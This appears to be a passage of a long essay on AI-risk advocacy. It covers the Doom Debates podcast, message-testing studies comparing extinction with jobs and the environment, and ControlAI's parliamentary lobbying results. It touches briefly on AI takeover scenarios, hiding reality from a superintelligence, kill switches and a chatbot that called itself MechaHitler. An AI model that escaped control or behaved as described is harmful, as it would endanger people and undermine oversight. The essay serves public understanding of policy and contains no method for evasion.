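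Every guest is asked, "What's your P(Doom)?" Many then go through what Shapira calls the Doom Train, a sequence of claims that together lead to the conclusion that AI will probably destroy humanity. Each claim is a stop where a sceptic may get off, such as the claim that machines can become far cleverer than people or that a clever machine need not be kind. This format helps identify which claim a sceptic rejects. But it also leaves sceptics to find the fault in Shapira's argument, and some would rather start with their own.

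Shapira's guests have included Yudkowsky, the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, the economics blogger Noah Smith, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. On *Doom Debates* in November 2025, Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, debated whether to ban superintelligence with Dean Ball, who had helped to write the Trump administration's AI plan. Another guest, a professional snowboarder turned programmer, refused to give a p(doom). Viewers can call in to live episodes. In an April 2026 *Live Q&A*, a caller wanted to train AI on an invented world so that it would never learn about the real one. Shapira replied that a superintelligence would notice signs that people were hiding things from it.

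About one in ten of the people he invites accept. Altman and Amodei have ignored him. When someone will not come, he can still make a reaction episode, in which he plays or reads out the person's claims and answers them point by point. He has made such episodes about the investor Ben Horowitz, who had compared open-source AI with nuclear proliferation, and the physicist Roger Penrose. Reaction episodes let a small show answer famous people without their permission, but those people are not there to reply, so the format serves the first aim better than the second.

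In February 2026 Shapira told the video makers that he had 150,000 YouTube subscribers, about 2,000 hours of viewing per video, and an audience that was 96 per cent male. He thought the show was about 1 per cent of the way to where it needed to be, but said this might mean he was halfway there, because audiences tend to grow exponentially. He told Berlinski's group that each episode got only a few thousand views, which suggests that most subscribers skip most episodes. He expected more women to watch as the show became popular but had little other plan for attracting them, and one of his listeners suggested inviting some women.

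By August the show was getting more than 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing and 10,000 podcast downloads a month, according to Shapira's *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* (2026). He gave no new subscriber count. At February's rate, one or two videos a week would have drawn between 9,000 and 17,000 hours a month, so viewing had risen slightly or, at best, somewhat more than doubled in six months. Even if viewing doubled every six months, it would take more than three years to grow a hundredfold, and Shapira expects AI to become uncontrollable within a "small single-digit number of years".

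Viewers provide nearly all of the show's funding. By August they had given over $200,000, including $150,000 from one person. The show spends $150,000 a year on production, mostly on a full-time producer, and Shapira takes no pay. Advertising brings in about $5,000 a year. In September Shapira reported another $50,000 from Daniel Brockman, enough to keep the same budget until the end of 2026. Shapira does not have to please advertisers or AI companies, but the show depends on a few rich people who already share his alarm, and their donations don't measure how many others it has persuaded.

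The show's notes include a request for listeners to support PauseAI and PauseAI US. On air, Shapira is vaguer about what they should do. When one of the video makers asked him, he mentioned writing to Congress, joining a protest and making AI a voting issue, but said he did not know which action would have the most effect. He thought sharing the show was among the most efficient actions.

### Riding the Doom Train with Destiny

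Steven Bonnell, known as Destiny, is a political streamer with millions of followers. Shapira's episode with him, *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End* (2026), took place the day after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Destiny said at the start that he had not read much on the subject. He put the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years, from AI or anything else, at under 1 per cent, and the chance of a disaster that left fewer than a tenth of people alive at under 5 per cent.

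Shapira divided the problem into whether AI could destroy humanity and whether it would. Destiny conceded the first point almost at once, agreeing that machines might far surpass the human brain and could probably manipulate people or break into computers well enough to win. He needed no persuading on the second either, and answered the hope that a very intelligent machine would be good by pointing out that intelligent humans farm animals. Although he accepted nearly every step of the argument, he still thought the chance of doom within ten years was probably below 1 per cent. When Shapira asked why, Destiny said he was just "vibing it out" and had not yet seen AI do anything that looked like a threat to humanity.

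Shapira agreed that life with AI was pleasant and getting better, but said it would keep improving until people could no longer switch the machines off, so present experience was a poor guide. Destiny replied with the best objection of the hour. He said the whole world understood what atomic bombs were after two had been used, and a limited AI disaster might make the danger of AI just as clear. Governments could then find the data centres by their power lines and heat. Shapira then turned to policy, describing treaties, preparations for a pause and remote shutoffs in chips. When he asked whether the world should get the off button ready, Destiny said "Probably".

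Shapira also thinks that a 2026 laptop could in principle run a superintelligence, because the human brain runs on twenty watts. If so, monitoring data centres will not work for long, which weakens the case for his own remedy. Destiny later asked whether someone might eventually build a superintelligence in a bedroom regardless of what governments did. Shapira conceded that even his ideal policy would probably gain only a few years.

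Destiny also guessed that there was a 15 to 25 per cent chance of a major warning within five to ten years, and was 90 per cent confident that people would then get AI under control. Together, those figures imply about a 2 per cent chance that a warning would come and doom would still follow. Asked one last time for his p(doom), this time over twenty years, he said, "I'll up it to five percent". Shapira cheered and told him that five was the lower edge of "the sane zone".

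It is unclear how much Destiny's view had changed. His estimate rose at least fivefold, and over a much shorter period, but he did not derive the new number from anything he had said, and he gave it after the host had repeatedly pressed him for a higher one. In his closing statement he said that, conceptually, his view was "still pretty much there", and that a serious hacking or physical attack by an AI would raise his estimate by 20 or 30 points almost instantly. He had agreed with most of the argument early on without being troubled by it, and he said himself that people may accept a danger intellectually and not feel it.

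Another guest, Liam Robins, moved from 3 per cent to 8 per cent, and Shapira also advertised that episode by its ending. Episodes in which the guest's view does not change make less exciting titles. Shapira told Berlinski's group that episodes like Robins's matter because viewers see "their heroes getting their minds changed". That may be true, but nobody seems to have asked Destiny's followers what they thought before and after his episode, or asked Destiny again a month later.

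Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, told Shapira in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable* that the show had pushed him to be more consistently candid about how scary he thinks the situation is. He was already worried but began to express more of that worry, which is closer to a shift in the Overton window than Destiny's four extra points.

### A bad restriction as a good precedent

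Shapira was appearing that day, 16 June 2026, on *AI in the AM*, a livestream that Labenz hosts with Prakash Narayanan. The White House had just used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's newest model. Shapira called the decision a "clown show". He thought the motives were bad, the explanations kept changing, and nobody had considered China or a treaty. He was happy anyway, because for years people had told campaigners that the government could not stop a leading AI company from doing what it liked, and now it had. He argued that, whatever the reasons for the decision, nobody in the technology industry could still think of themselves as untouchable. Elmore made the same argument that week and called the order a "partial pause".

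Narayanan agreed that the industry had been deluded to think itself safe from government, but he said regulation without a clear structure looked "selective and vengeful almost" and called it a small tyranny. He said officials were leaking competing stories that they might not be willing to repeat to Congress, and he worried that all this would make technology companies mistrust the government. Shapira accepted most of this and blamed the Trump administration's lack of discipline, but said he still considered the outcome a win.

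The precedent is real, but Shapira is too confident about who will use it and how. A company that has watched the government punish a competitor on shifting grounds has good reason to fight the next restriction, even a sensible one. Labenz remarked that Anthropic and OpenAI were open to some kind of coordinated slowdown but did not want this "haphazard pause button". PauseAI's treaty would require companies and governments to trust inspectors for years. The precedent shows that Washington can give orders to an American company, but the main doubts about a pause were whether politicians would accept the consequences of a long halt and whether other countries would join.

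Labenz then asked Shapira what he would stop. Shapira said he would allow no more upgrades to frontier capabilities for a while but would leave existing models running. The pause could end once researchers had a theory of what a superintelligence would want and how it would behave. He admitted that policy was not really his field. Narayanan thought voters would never accept a pause. He said companies were about to spend a trillion dollars or more on computing, and if progress stopped, the economy would fall into a depression, which people would weigh against a "vague and unspecified claim of disaster". Shapira expected no depression, because today's models could still create trillions of dollars of value, but he agreed that everyone, himself included, would be "bummed".

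### Other shows, and a school for their makers

Shapira knows of only one other accessible show, John Sherman's podcast *For Humanity*, that says outright that p(doom) is high. In July 2025, Doom Debates announced that Shapira was also joining *Warning Shots*, a weekly programme on Sherman's AI Risk Network. Shapira admires Sherman's bluntness but thinks he lets guests get away with bad opinions.

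A presenter can say that doom is likely without asking for a pause, and many popular channels mainly explain the issue. Their viewers may well end up wanting a pause, but the channels do not exist to demand one. Rob Miles has made videos about AI safety for years, and da Rui and Fournes class him as a science educator, who helps the public understand the problem while groups like theirs organise the public. *AI in Context* comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose concerns include AI. It has had more total views than *Doom Debates*, thanks to polished films about the AI 2027 scenario and about the time Elon Musk's chatbot called itself MechaHitler. On *Species*, Drew Spartz presents documentary-style videos about advanced AI.

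The video makers who heard Shapira's talk in February belonged to the Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco programme that gives online creators mentoring, money and help with production. Its founder, Akshay Singh, says it is for people who want to inform the world about AI safety, and does not mention any policy. Singh put his p(doom) at 10 to 20 per cent. The fellows' estimates ranged from about 10 to 80 per cent, though the man who gave the highest was assuming that somebody builds superintelligence. One 19-year-old had no estimate, and Shapira told him to get one that day. Shapira urged all the fellows to say explicitly that p(doom) is "insanely high", to make it acceptable for others to say so.

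Some of them had reason to doubt this would work for them. Inken, a fellow from Berlin, said that when she tells people they will all die within two years, they scroll past or get angry, and she asked how to make them listen. Shapira said everyone was grappling with that and she could probably answer it as well as he could. He had noticed the difficulty himself. His alarming posts used to spread widely when ChatGPT was new and people were "more suggestible", but by 2026 most people on Twitter had made up their minds.

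Other fellows had started differently. Lauren, who reviews books, was "drip-feeding" the subject to followers who are hostile to anything involving AI. Janet, a former lawyer in London, makes short videos about AI at work and hopes to lead her viewers "from the tactical to the existential".

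## The case for starting with harms people already feel

Inken's viewers scroll past when she tells them they will die, as a second group of campaigners would expect. Many in this group also worry about extinction, but they think it is the wrong subject to open with. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, described a "mobilization gap" in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. In polls, most people say they are concerned about AI and want stronger regulation, but few protest, join a group or press their representatives. These campaigners would start with harms people already see or expect soon, and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

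### Why extinction may be hard to act on

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out this view in detail in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which surveys public attitudes to AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want voters to demand protection from it. But they think three years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement, and they blame three psychological barriers.

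One of the three barriers is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, a reminder of death makes people cling to their existing beliefs and avoid the subject. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would therefore catch their attention and quickly lose it. The evidence for this barrier is the weakest of the three. In a project published in 2022, about twenty laboratories tried to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments and found no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI.

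People also underestimate compound growth. Something that doubles every month is about 4,000 times larger after a year, and even educated people who know about this bias tend to guess far too low. The fear that AI will soon build better AI depends on such growth, so it can feel unrealistic even to someone who follows the argument. In *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who knows a fair amount about AI admits, "I see all the graphs go up, but I don't feel it."

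The third barrier is that nobody has lived through an AI takeover. People engage more readily with information they can relate to their own lives, and most of their ideas of a takeover come from films like *The Terminator*, which make the danger look like fiction. Some campaigners add that if everyone dies in the story, there is nobody to rescue.

Nuclear war is an awkward counterexample, because it also threatens everyone and the campaign against it became a mass movement. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, affected American opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is a fair answer, but it implies that extinction warnings should work better once AI has done something frightening in public, as it arguably did in the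 security incidents of summer 2026.

The paper contrasts extinction with a harm that people found easy to imagine. In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Google searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the British summit that November, but they rose in August 2025 along with searches about AI and suicide. But searches measure curiosity, and curiosity about extinction also rose and faded in 2023. The team calls this evidence illustrative and says that membership or donation figures would be better evidence.

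### Jobs and children in an American test

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Market researchers call this maximum difference scaling. It stops people from rating everything highly, and a message picked as most and least compelling equally often scores zero.

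| Theme | Average score | Groups that responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, with the least variation between messages | Women, and people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Below zero | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Below zero | People aged 35 to 44 |
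| Extinction | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who still ranked it fourth |

Only three messages represented each theme. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored zero. Extinction came last or second to last in most groups, so its poor result is probably less dependent on a single message.

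The test ranked the messages but could not show whether any of them would make people act. It also averaged everyone's responses, while a protest movement depends on a committed few. If 95 out of 100 people disliked a message about extinction and the other five gave up their weekends to campaign, that message could still come last. Trippenbach and colleagues partly recognise this when they describe people already working on AI safety as unusually able to think about mortal danger and remain effective.

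Jobs also have a weakness as a starting point. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs was widespread and many people wanted the government to act, but AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in any of the three countries.

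### The environment in a British trial

Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, reported in March 2026. The lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards. It compared 11 arguments about harms from AI, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction, and measured how willing people were to act. It also offered participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed.

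On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the other scores relative to the highest. If so, the 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers would act, or that reading about extinction had almost no effect. The petition figure covers everyone in the trial, so it cannot confirm the ranking.

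Cathy Rogers, the lab's research director, discussed the results with two campaigners against data centres. *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) reports that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The lab also found that people were more willing to act on harms that were happening now and harms to others they felt responsible for. Data centres fit this pattern well. A company that wants to build one in a particular place needs planning permission and a water permit, and residents know which officials to blame for approving them. Extinction is a possible future harm, and residents have no local permit decision to oppose.

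The link with anger is only a correlation, and people who were already inclined to act may have been angrier. Extinction warnings can also be angry. Jacob Coxon's attack on OpenAI and Anthropic gave readers someone to blame, which the one-sentence statement of 2023 did not. Testing that kind of message would be more useful to PauseAI than comparing messages about extinction and water bills again.

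The lab has some stake in the results. One of Rogers' co-authors, Philip Eubanks, runs the Climate Emergency Fund, which has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups that organise around data centres and AI. Manifund lists the same fund among the lab's recent donors. Registering the plan limits how much this could affect the analysis, but the lab still chose and wrote the arguments.

The two studies ranked jobs differently. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental messages, but well behind the environment in Britain. American participants also compared messages directly, so they may have picked the subject that worried them most, while the British trial measured willingness to act after reading. Rogers and colleagues note that jobs are the harm people mention most often without prompting. A campaigner who relies on polls of concern might therefore choose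 jobs and get less action than expected.

Extinction came last in both studies, although they used different methods in different countries. This is reasonably good evidence that a short text about extinction is a poor way to move an average adult who has not asked to hear about it. It is weaker evidence about long podcasts or campaigns that last for years. The lab warned donors that messages that work in a controlled setting might not work outside it. News can also change the results. More participants wrote angrily about child safety when a scandal over sexualised images made by Musk's chatbot, Grok, was at its peak.

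### A march and a petition

Supporters of this approach also point to turnout. The London march on 28 February 2026 drew 300 people for PauseAI. In the same period, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town against a proposed data centre collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead.

The gap is striking, but signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march. The petitioners also wanted to stop a single project near their homes, while the marchers wanted a worldwide treaty. People cite this petition partly because it won, and many others must have failed. PauseAI organised the march with another group, Pull the Plug, so some of the 300 may have come for reasons other than extinction. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence drew far more signatures than the petition, though people anywhere in the world could sign it. The turnout figures are consistent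 with local harms mobilising people more easily, but also with easy actions attracting more people than hard ones.

### From a narrow harm to a general rule

Near-term harms may draw more people to meetings, but people who fear human extinction need the resulting laws to cover more than the original complaint. Trippenbach and colleagues think such laws can. For example, a law that responds to suicides linked to chatbots might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for harm, and protection for employees who report problems. Regulators could later use the same powers and staff against more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate worries about clean air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, though they offer the comparison as a guide to thinking, not a prediction.

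Britain's Online Safety Act shows that a narrow harm can lead to a broad law. Molly Russell, aged 14, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online, and her father campaigned for years to make platforms responsible for what they show children. The 2023 Act went well beyond that, with a regulator and duties that ministers can extend, and the government has since moved to cover AI chatbots. But the Act regulates what reaches users, not which models a company may train, and extending it that far would be a much bigger step than adding chatbots.

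Some voters may support AI rules without hearing about extinction. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes research in which people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". However, none of the six would pause development, and agreeing with a policy in a survey is much easier than campaigning for it.

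Trippenbach and colleagues admit that their plan could get no further than content warnings or age limits for chatbots, which might calm the public without giving regulators any power over frontier models. They want campaigners to keep presenting each harm as a sign of a wider problem. That takes discipline, and a parent who has just won an age limit may reasonably stop campaigning.

### Would the new allies support a limit on frontier AI?

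Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI, doubts that anger about data centres will carry over to concern about advanced AI. In a poll by the news site Heatmap that let opponents of data centres give their reasons in their own words, very few mentioned anything like losing control of AI. These opponents may still be open to persuasion, but they have not yet asked for limits on the models themselves.

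Masley also thinks local bans do little to slow AI. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked centres were built in another state. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local ban that has stopped one. New restrictions would therefore mainly make existing AI slower and more expensive to use.

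Masley is more worried that a moratorium on data centres will replace regulation. Suppose one candidate wants strict rules for the most powerful models and another wants to ban data centres. He fears voters will see the second as tougher on AI and feel that the problem is under control once the ban passes. He says he is unsure about this, and some politicians want both, including Bernie Sanders, who has campaigned against data centres and superintelligence.

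The environmental argument also raises a question of honesty. Masley, best known for arguing that people exaggerate AI's environmental harm, says many popular claims about data centres and water are misleading. Social Change Lab measured how persuasive the environmental argument was, not whether it was accurate. If Masley is even partly right, a safety campaign that uses the argument may make the public less likely to trust its claims about extinction.

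Past campaigns on particular harms have not always connected with one another. Waging Nonviolence (2025) cites Robert Williams, a Black man from Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, and credits anger over his case with bans in cities such as San Francisco. His case could not have led to San Francisco's ban, which passed in 2019, before his arrest in January 2020. But the article is right to call such campaigns "disparate and localized". A city that stops its police from using one tool has not taken a position on superintelligence.

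### What extinction warnings can still do

Campaigners may be able to talk about both extinction and present harms without one message undermining the other. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a common complaint from 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, using headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. The experiments measured concern, so they do not show that warnings about extinction get people to protest.

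It is also unclear how hard anyone had tried to build a mass movement around extinction before these studies. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, AI safety advocates had worked mostly behind the scenes, in laboratories, governments and think tanks. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* also expresses doubt that they had tried very hard to reach the public. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the lack of a mass movement as evidence against the extinction message, but open letters and press coverage are not enough to organise people. Da Rui and Fournes could reasonably answer that PauseAI's budget was too small to test the message well.

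In September 2026, after both studies had ended, Coxon's post reached probably the largest audience of any warning about AI. The studies had tested short texts on people with no particular reason to trust the source, whereas Coxon was an insider whose former colleagues backed him. The summer's incidents may also have made the danger easier to picture.

Trippenbach and colleagues doubted that attention to extinction would turn into pressure. They never denied that extinction could attract attention, so a huge audience does not refute them. The senators who reacted within days did so before there was any mass campaign, and they may have been responding more to the headlines or their own alarm than to voters. Counts of new members, letters to Congress and repeat protesters in the months after the post would be a better test of whether the audience acted.

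## The case for dealing with lawmakers instead of the public

Some campaigners lead with extinction and others with jobs or water bills, but both groups want many voters to press their representatives. Anton Leicht and Gabriel Alfour would go to the representatives first, for almost opposite reasons. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks rousing the public makes good AI policy harder to write. Alfour, who devised the campaign group ControlAI's lobbying plan, thinks most politicians have never heard the case because the people who could have made it were afraid of sounding extreme.

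### What attention does to a policy

In *Seductive Salience*, an essay from April 2026, Leicht expects politicians to follow the economy and their existing quarrels even after voters come to care about AI. Advocates often assume that politicians will instead act on what voters think about AI. Leicht argues that once AI job losses become a prominent issue, people will blame AI for unemployment from any cause, and that support for AI laws will then depend more on consumer prices than on anything AI does.

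One reason is that AI's real effects are hard to see. People do not credit AI for faster drug discovery or slightly higher growth, but they may blame it for layoffs even when something else caused them. Several of the dangers that worry Leicht most, such as misuse in biology, may come without a clear public warning. Politicians therefore attach AI to whatever they were already saying. Bernie Sanders had long fought big corporations before he called for a pause, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, criticized big technology companies before he turned against the AI laboratories. How hard such politicians push depends on whether AI helps their main message and on how voters feel about the state of the country, and AI policy specialists control neither of these.

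Public attention is still effective for blocking proposals. When Republicans tried to stop states from passing AI laws, their opponents ranged from artists in Nashville to people warning of doom on Steve Bannon's podcast. They won because they only had to agree on opposing the proposal. Leicht says the coalition began to split once the debate turned to what to pass instead.

In an August 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he applied this to pausing AI. Someone afraid of losing a job wants companies to stop putting AI agents into offices, but may not mind if the same companies keep building better models for their own use. Someone afraid of extinction should mind very much, because the scenarios they fear involve a company losing control of a model it runs internally, or somebody stealing one. This directly challenges the hope that laws against a narrow harm will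 grow to cover frontier models.

A British campaign counts against Leicht's general rule. In 2005 Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, which got some 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change. According to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 412 MPs signed a motion in support, and in November 2008 the Climate Change Act became the world's first binding national climate law. Public attention did not harm that policy, probably because the campaigners had a bill ready for people to demand.

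### Leicht's two kinds of work

Leicht would accept that explanation, since he himself advises having ideas ready for one of his two categories of policy work, which he calls "riding the dragon". This category covers issues that will attract attention whatever anyone does, and issues on which nothing can happen without attention. His example is large-scale redistribution to people who lose work to AI, because politicians will not quietly agree to move that much money. He advises advocates to work out in advance what politicians will want to say once an issue attracts attention, and to offer them a sound policy that fits. For instance, advocates might persuade likely populists that a higher corporate income tax is as good a slogan as a tax on AI usage, and a much better policy.

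Leicht's other category is work that should stay out of public view, on issues where a nearly right policy can be worse than none. He includes international treaties and the regulation of frontier models. Heavy-handed rules on releasing a model, for example, may encourage a company to keep its best systems for internal use, where outsiders know less about them. He thinks a popular movement for a pause is "doomed to fail" and expects any progress on international safety cooperation to come from high-level meetings that the public barely notices.

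He suggests that industry and its critics use their political spending together to keep such issues quiet. Most politicians have no stake in a subject before they first raise it, so he thinks it is not hard to persuade them to talk about something else.

Leicht has less to offer on problems that need both precision and public pressure. Advocates of regulation often object that companies will spend heavily to avoid any rules, so only voters can force them to negotiate. He calls that a rational reaction and tells the companies to compromise now, because an angry public will impose something worse later. But this threat works only if the companies believe that the anger is coming, and the campaigners Leicht criticises do much to convince them.

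### A bill to send a message

Leicht's main example of attention backfiring is a proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium on new data centres. He thinks their wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, because the subject fits its argument that unchecked corporations threaten people. AI safety advocates sped up that shift and supplied some of the language. He calls the proposal "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea" and says it was so incoherent that even sympathisers defended it only as a way to send a message. He would rather the advocates had given the two politicians tested ideas about workers and redistribution before they proposed a moratorium.

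He concedes that this "sounds a lot like success", and that people who expect doom may reasonably take any progress they can get. But he complains that the campaigners made both very good and very bad outcomes more likely without improving the policy. That is a fair description of the bill. It is less clear that his alternative was available, since a socialist with a national following usually takes positions without waiting for a think tank's advice.

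Leicht also worries that his advice is undemocratic, because it would delay the public's say on a technology that may change everyone's life. He writes that the concern "keeps me up, too". He answers that voters elect representatives to work out solutions and then judge them on their record. He wants to give officials until at least the next presidential election, in November 2028, to build that record.

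Legislatures handle most subjects that way, but not usually while two sets of lobbyists pay to keep a subject out of elections. Voters cannot judge a lawmaker's record if nobody has told them it matters. The timetable is also awkward, because by September 2026 Amodei was warning about what AI agents might do within six to twelve months.

### Alfour's complaint about silence

In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) attributes the lack of good policy to what lawmakers don't know more than to public opinion. Alfour writes that most lawmakers have not heard of superintelligence, the risk of extinction or what it would take to prevent either. Before ControlAI began briefing them, experts had warned that these topics were too far outside the Overton window for politicians to listen. Some recommended speaking of "downside risks" or sticking to current issues. Alfour does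 not name these experts, but Elmore heard much the same in Berkeley in 2023.

Alfour describes political work as four steps: getting someone's attention, informing them, persuading them to care and helping them act. Alfour considers the third step the easiest, because lawmakers already want to stay alive, and says ControlAI more or less skips it. Most organisations treat this step as the hard one, so they worry about respectability. The evidence Alfour shows lawmakers most often is the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023.

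The "Spectre" of the title is the process by which people who fear extinction keep finding respectable reasons not to mention it. A worried investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join an AI company's safety department, and a policy specialist can join a think tank that rarely uses the word "extinction". Each choice is defensible, but Alfour argues that together they left the public and politicians uninformed for ten years while the companies got a head start. ControlAI had itself campaigned on deepfakes (fake videos and images made with AI) before it raised the money to concentrate on superintelligence.

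Others who lobby officials report similar ignorance among them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers, includes a guess that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned an AI takeover. The essay also describes a joint letter by about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. The letter named no risks because its drafters feared that officials would stop reading.

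The same essay is much less optimistic about persuasion. It cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods researchers have tested, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect. A half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff should therefore achieve almost nothing unless other people repeat the message. However, that evidence concerns voters with settled opinions, and a lawmaker who has never heard of a subject may be easier to persuade.

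### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two parts. The first is to write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. These include bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on precursors such as automated AI research, a licensing system for advanced AI, and a rule that companies must show, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. The second is to inform everyone with a role in the democratic process, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position.

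In Britain, about three staff members did this work in five steps. The results come from lgonza and cover December 2024 to 5 May 2026.

| Step | What ControlAI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cold outreach | Staff email lawmakers they have never met | No contacts at the start |
| Briefing | They explain the risk of extinction, in person or online | More than 160 meetings |
| Sign-up | They ask the lawmaker to sign a statement | 125 supporters |
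| Public statement | They encourage supporters to speak or write about the risk | 20 statements |
| Parliamentary action | They help supporters to start debates and propose laws | Two House of Lords debates and one amendment |

The pilot won over 20 supporters in less than three months, or more than one in three of the lawmakers briefed. By May 2026 the rate was 48.5 per cent, counting only people who had not backed the campaign before their meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce at most about 80 supporters. The other 45 or so must have signed by email or before the briefing began, so they either agreed already or needed even less persuading than Alfour supposes.

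ControlAI has since taken the plan abroad. In March, it reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in the United States (ControlAI, 2026). In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliament held a series of hearings at which ControlAI's staff testified.

ControlAI also works through the public. Constituents have used its website to send more than 160,000 messages to British and American politicians, and it pays for videos, including an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The messages seem to have added little to the British signature count, since lgonza estimates that they directly produced five to ten signatures.

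### What a signature is worth

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and found that it signed up about 94 parliamentarians a year. Only the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union, were as fast, and both had advantages that ControlAI lacked. The comparison comes from friends, since lgonza belongs to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. It also contains an awkward fact for anyone who would bypass the public. The campaigns that went on to change the law or the constitution had built up popular support as well.

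Of the 125 supporters, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and the rest were split almost equally between the two houses at Westminster. About 7 per cent of the House of Commons therefore supported the statement. A similar share of the US Congress, 40 members, had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI by the middle of 2026, though ControlAI had only about one person working there. Talking about a danger is easier than signing a statement about it, but the American figure suggests that some British lawmakers would have come to support the statement without a briefing.

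The statement is also fairly mild. Signatories note that Nobel laureates and chief executives have warned of extinction, agree that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, but they do not ask for a pause or a ban. For a Labour MP, signing largely meant reminding a Labour government of its own promise, though lgonza rates this as a demanding request.

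A sceptical reader on the forum LessWrong, where *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* appeared, looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found that only one seemed to have said anything in public about superintelligence. The reader also found that 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, which suggests that it is not hard to collect a few dozen names for a statement critical of AI. Another reader distinguished "fake" political acts, such as signing something vague, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that costs an industry a lot of money. Giving lawmakers information may be enough to get the fake acts, but the real ones need lawmakers who share the underlying view of the danger.

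Some supporters have done more than sign. In February 2026 Hunt, a Labour peer, called in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* for Britain to lead an international pause. In March, 11 MPs from three parties backed an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft. It would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. The government has since rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

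This record refutes the experts who told Alfour that politicians could not be talked to about extinction, but it is much weaker evidence that persuasion is easy. About half of the politicians who accepted a meeting declined to sign a mild statement afterwards, and those who accepted were presumably more open-minded than the many who never answered the email.

### Quiet compromise or the whole claim

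Both writers want officials to understand how dangerous advanced AI may become. Leicht said in August that good safety policy needs "almost technocratic, policymaker-level awareness", and a ControlAI briefing might help create it. They disagree about what lawmakers should do next. ControlAI asks them for public commitments, but Leicht would see each one as another step towards the loud, imprecise politics he wants to avoid. He would rather they negotiate a narrow rule with industry. Alfour thinks talk of "practical compromises" should wait until every politician knows about the risk, and he attributes a preference for respectable half-measures to the Spectre.

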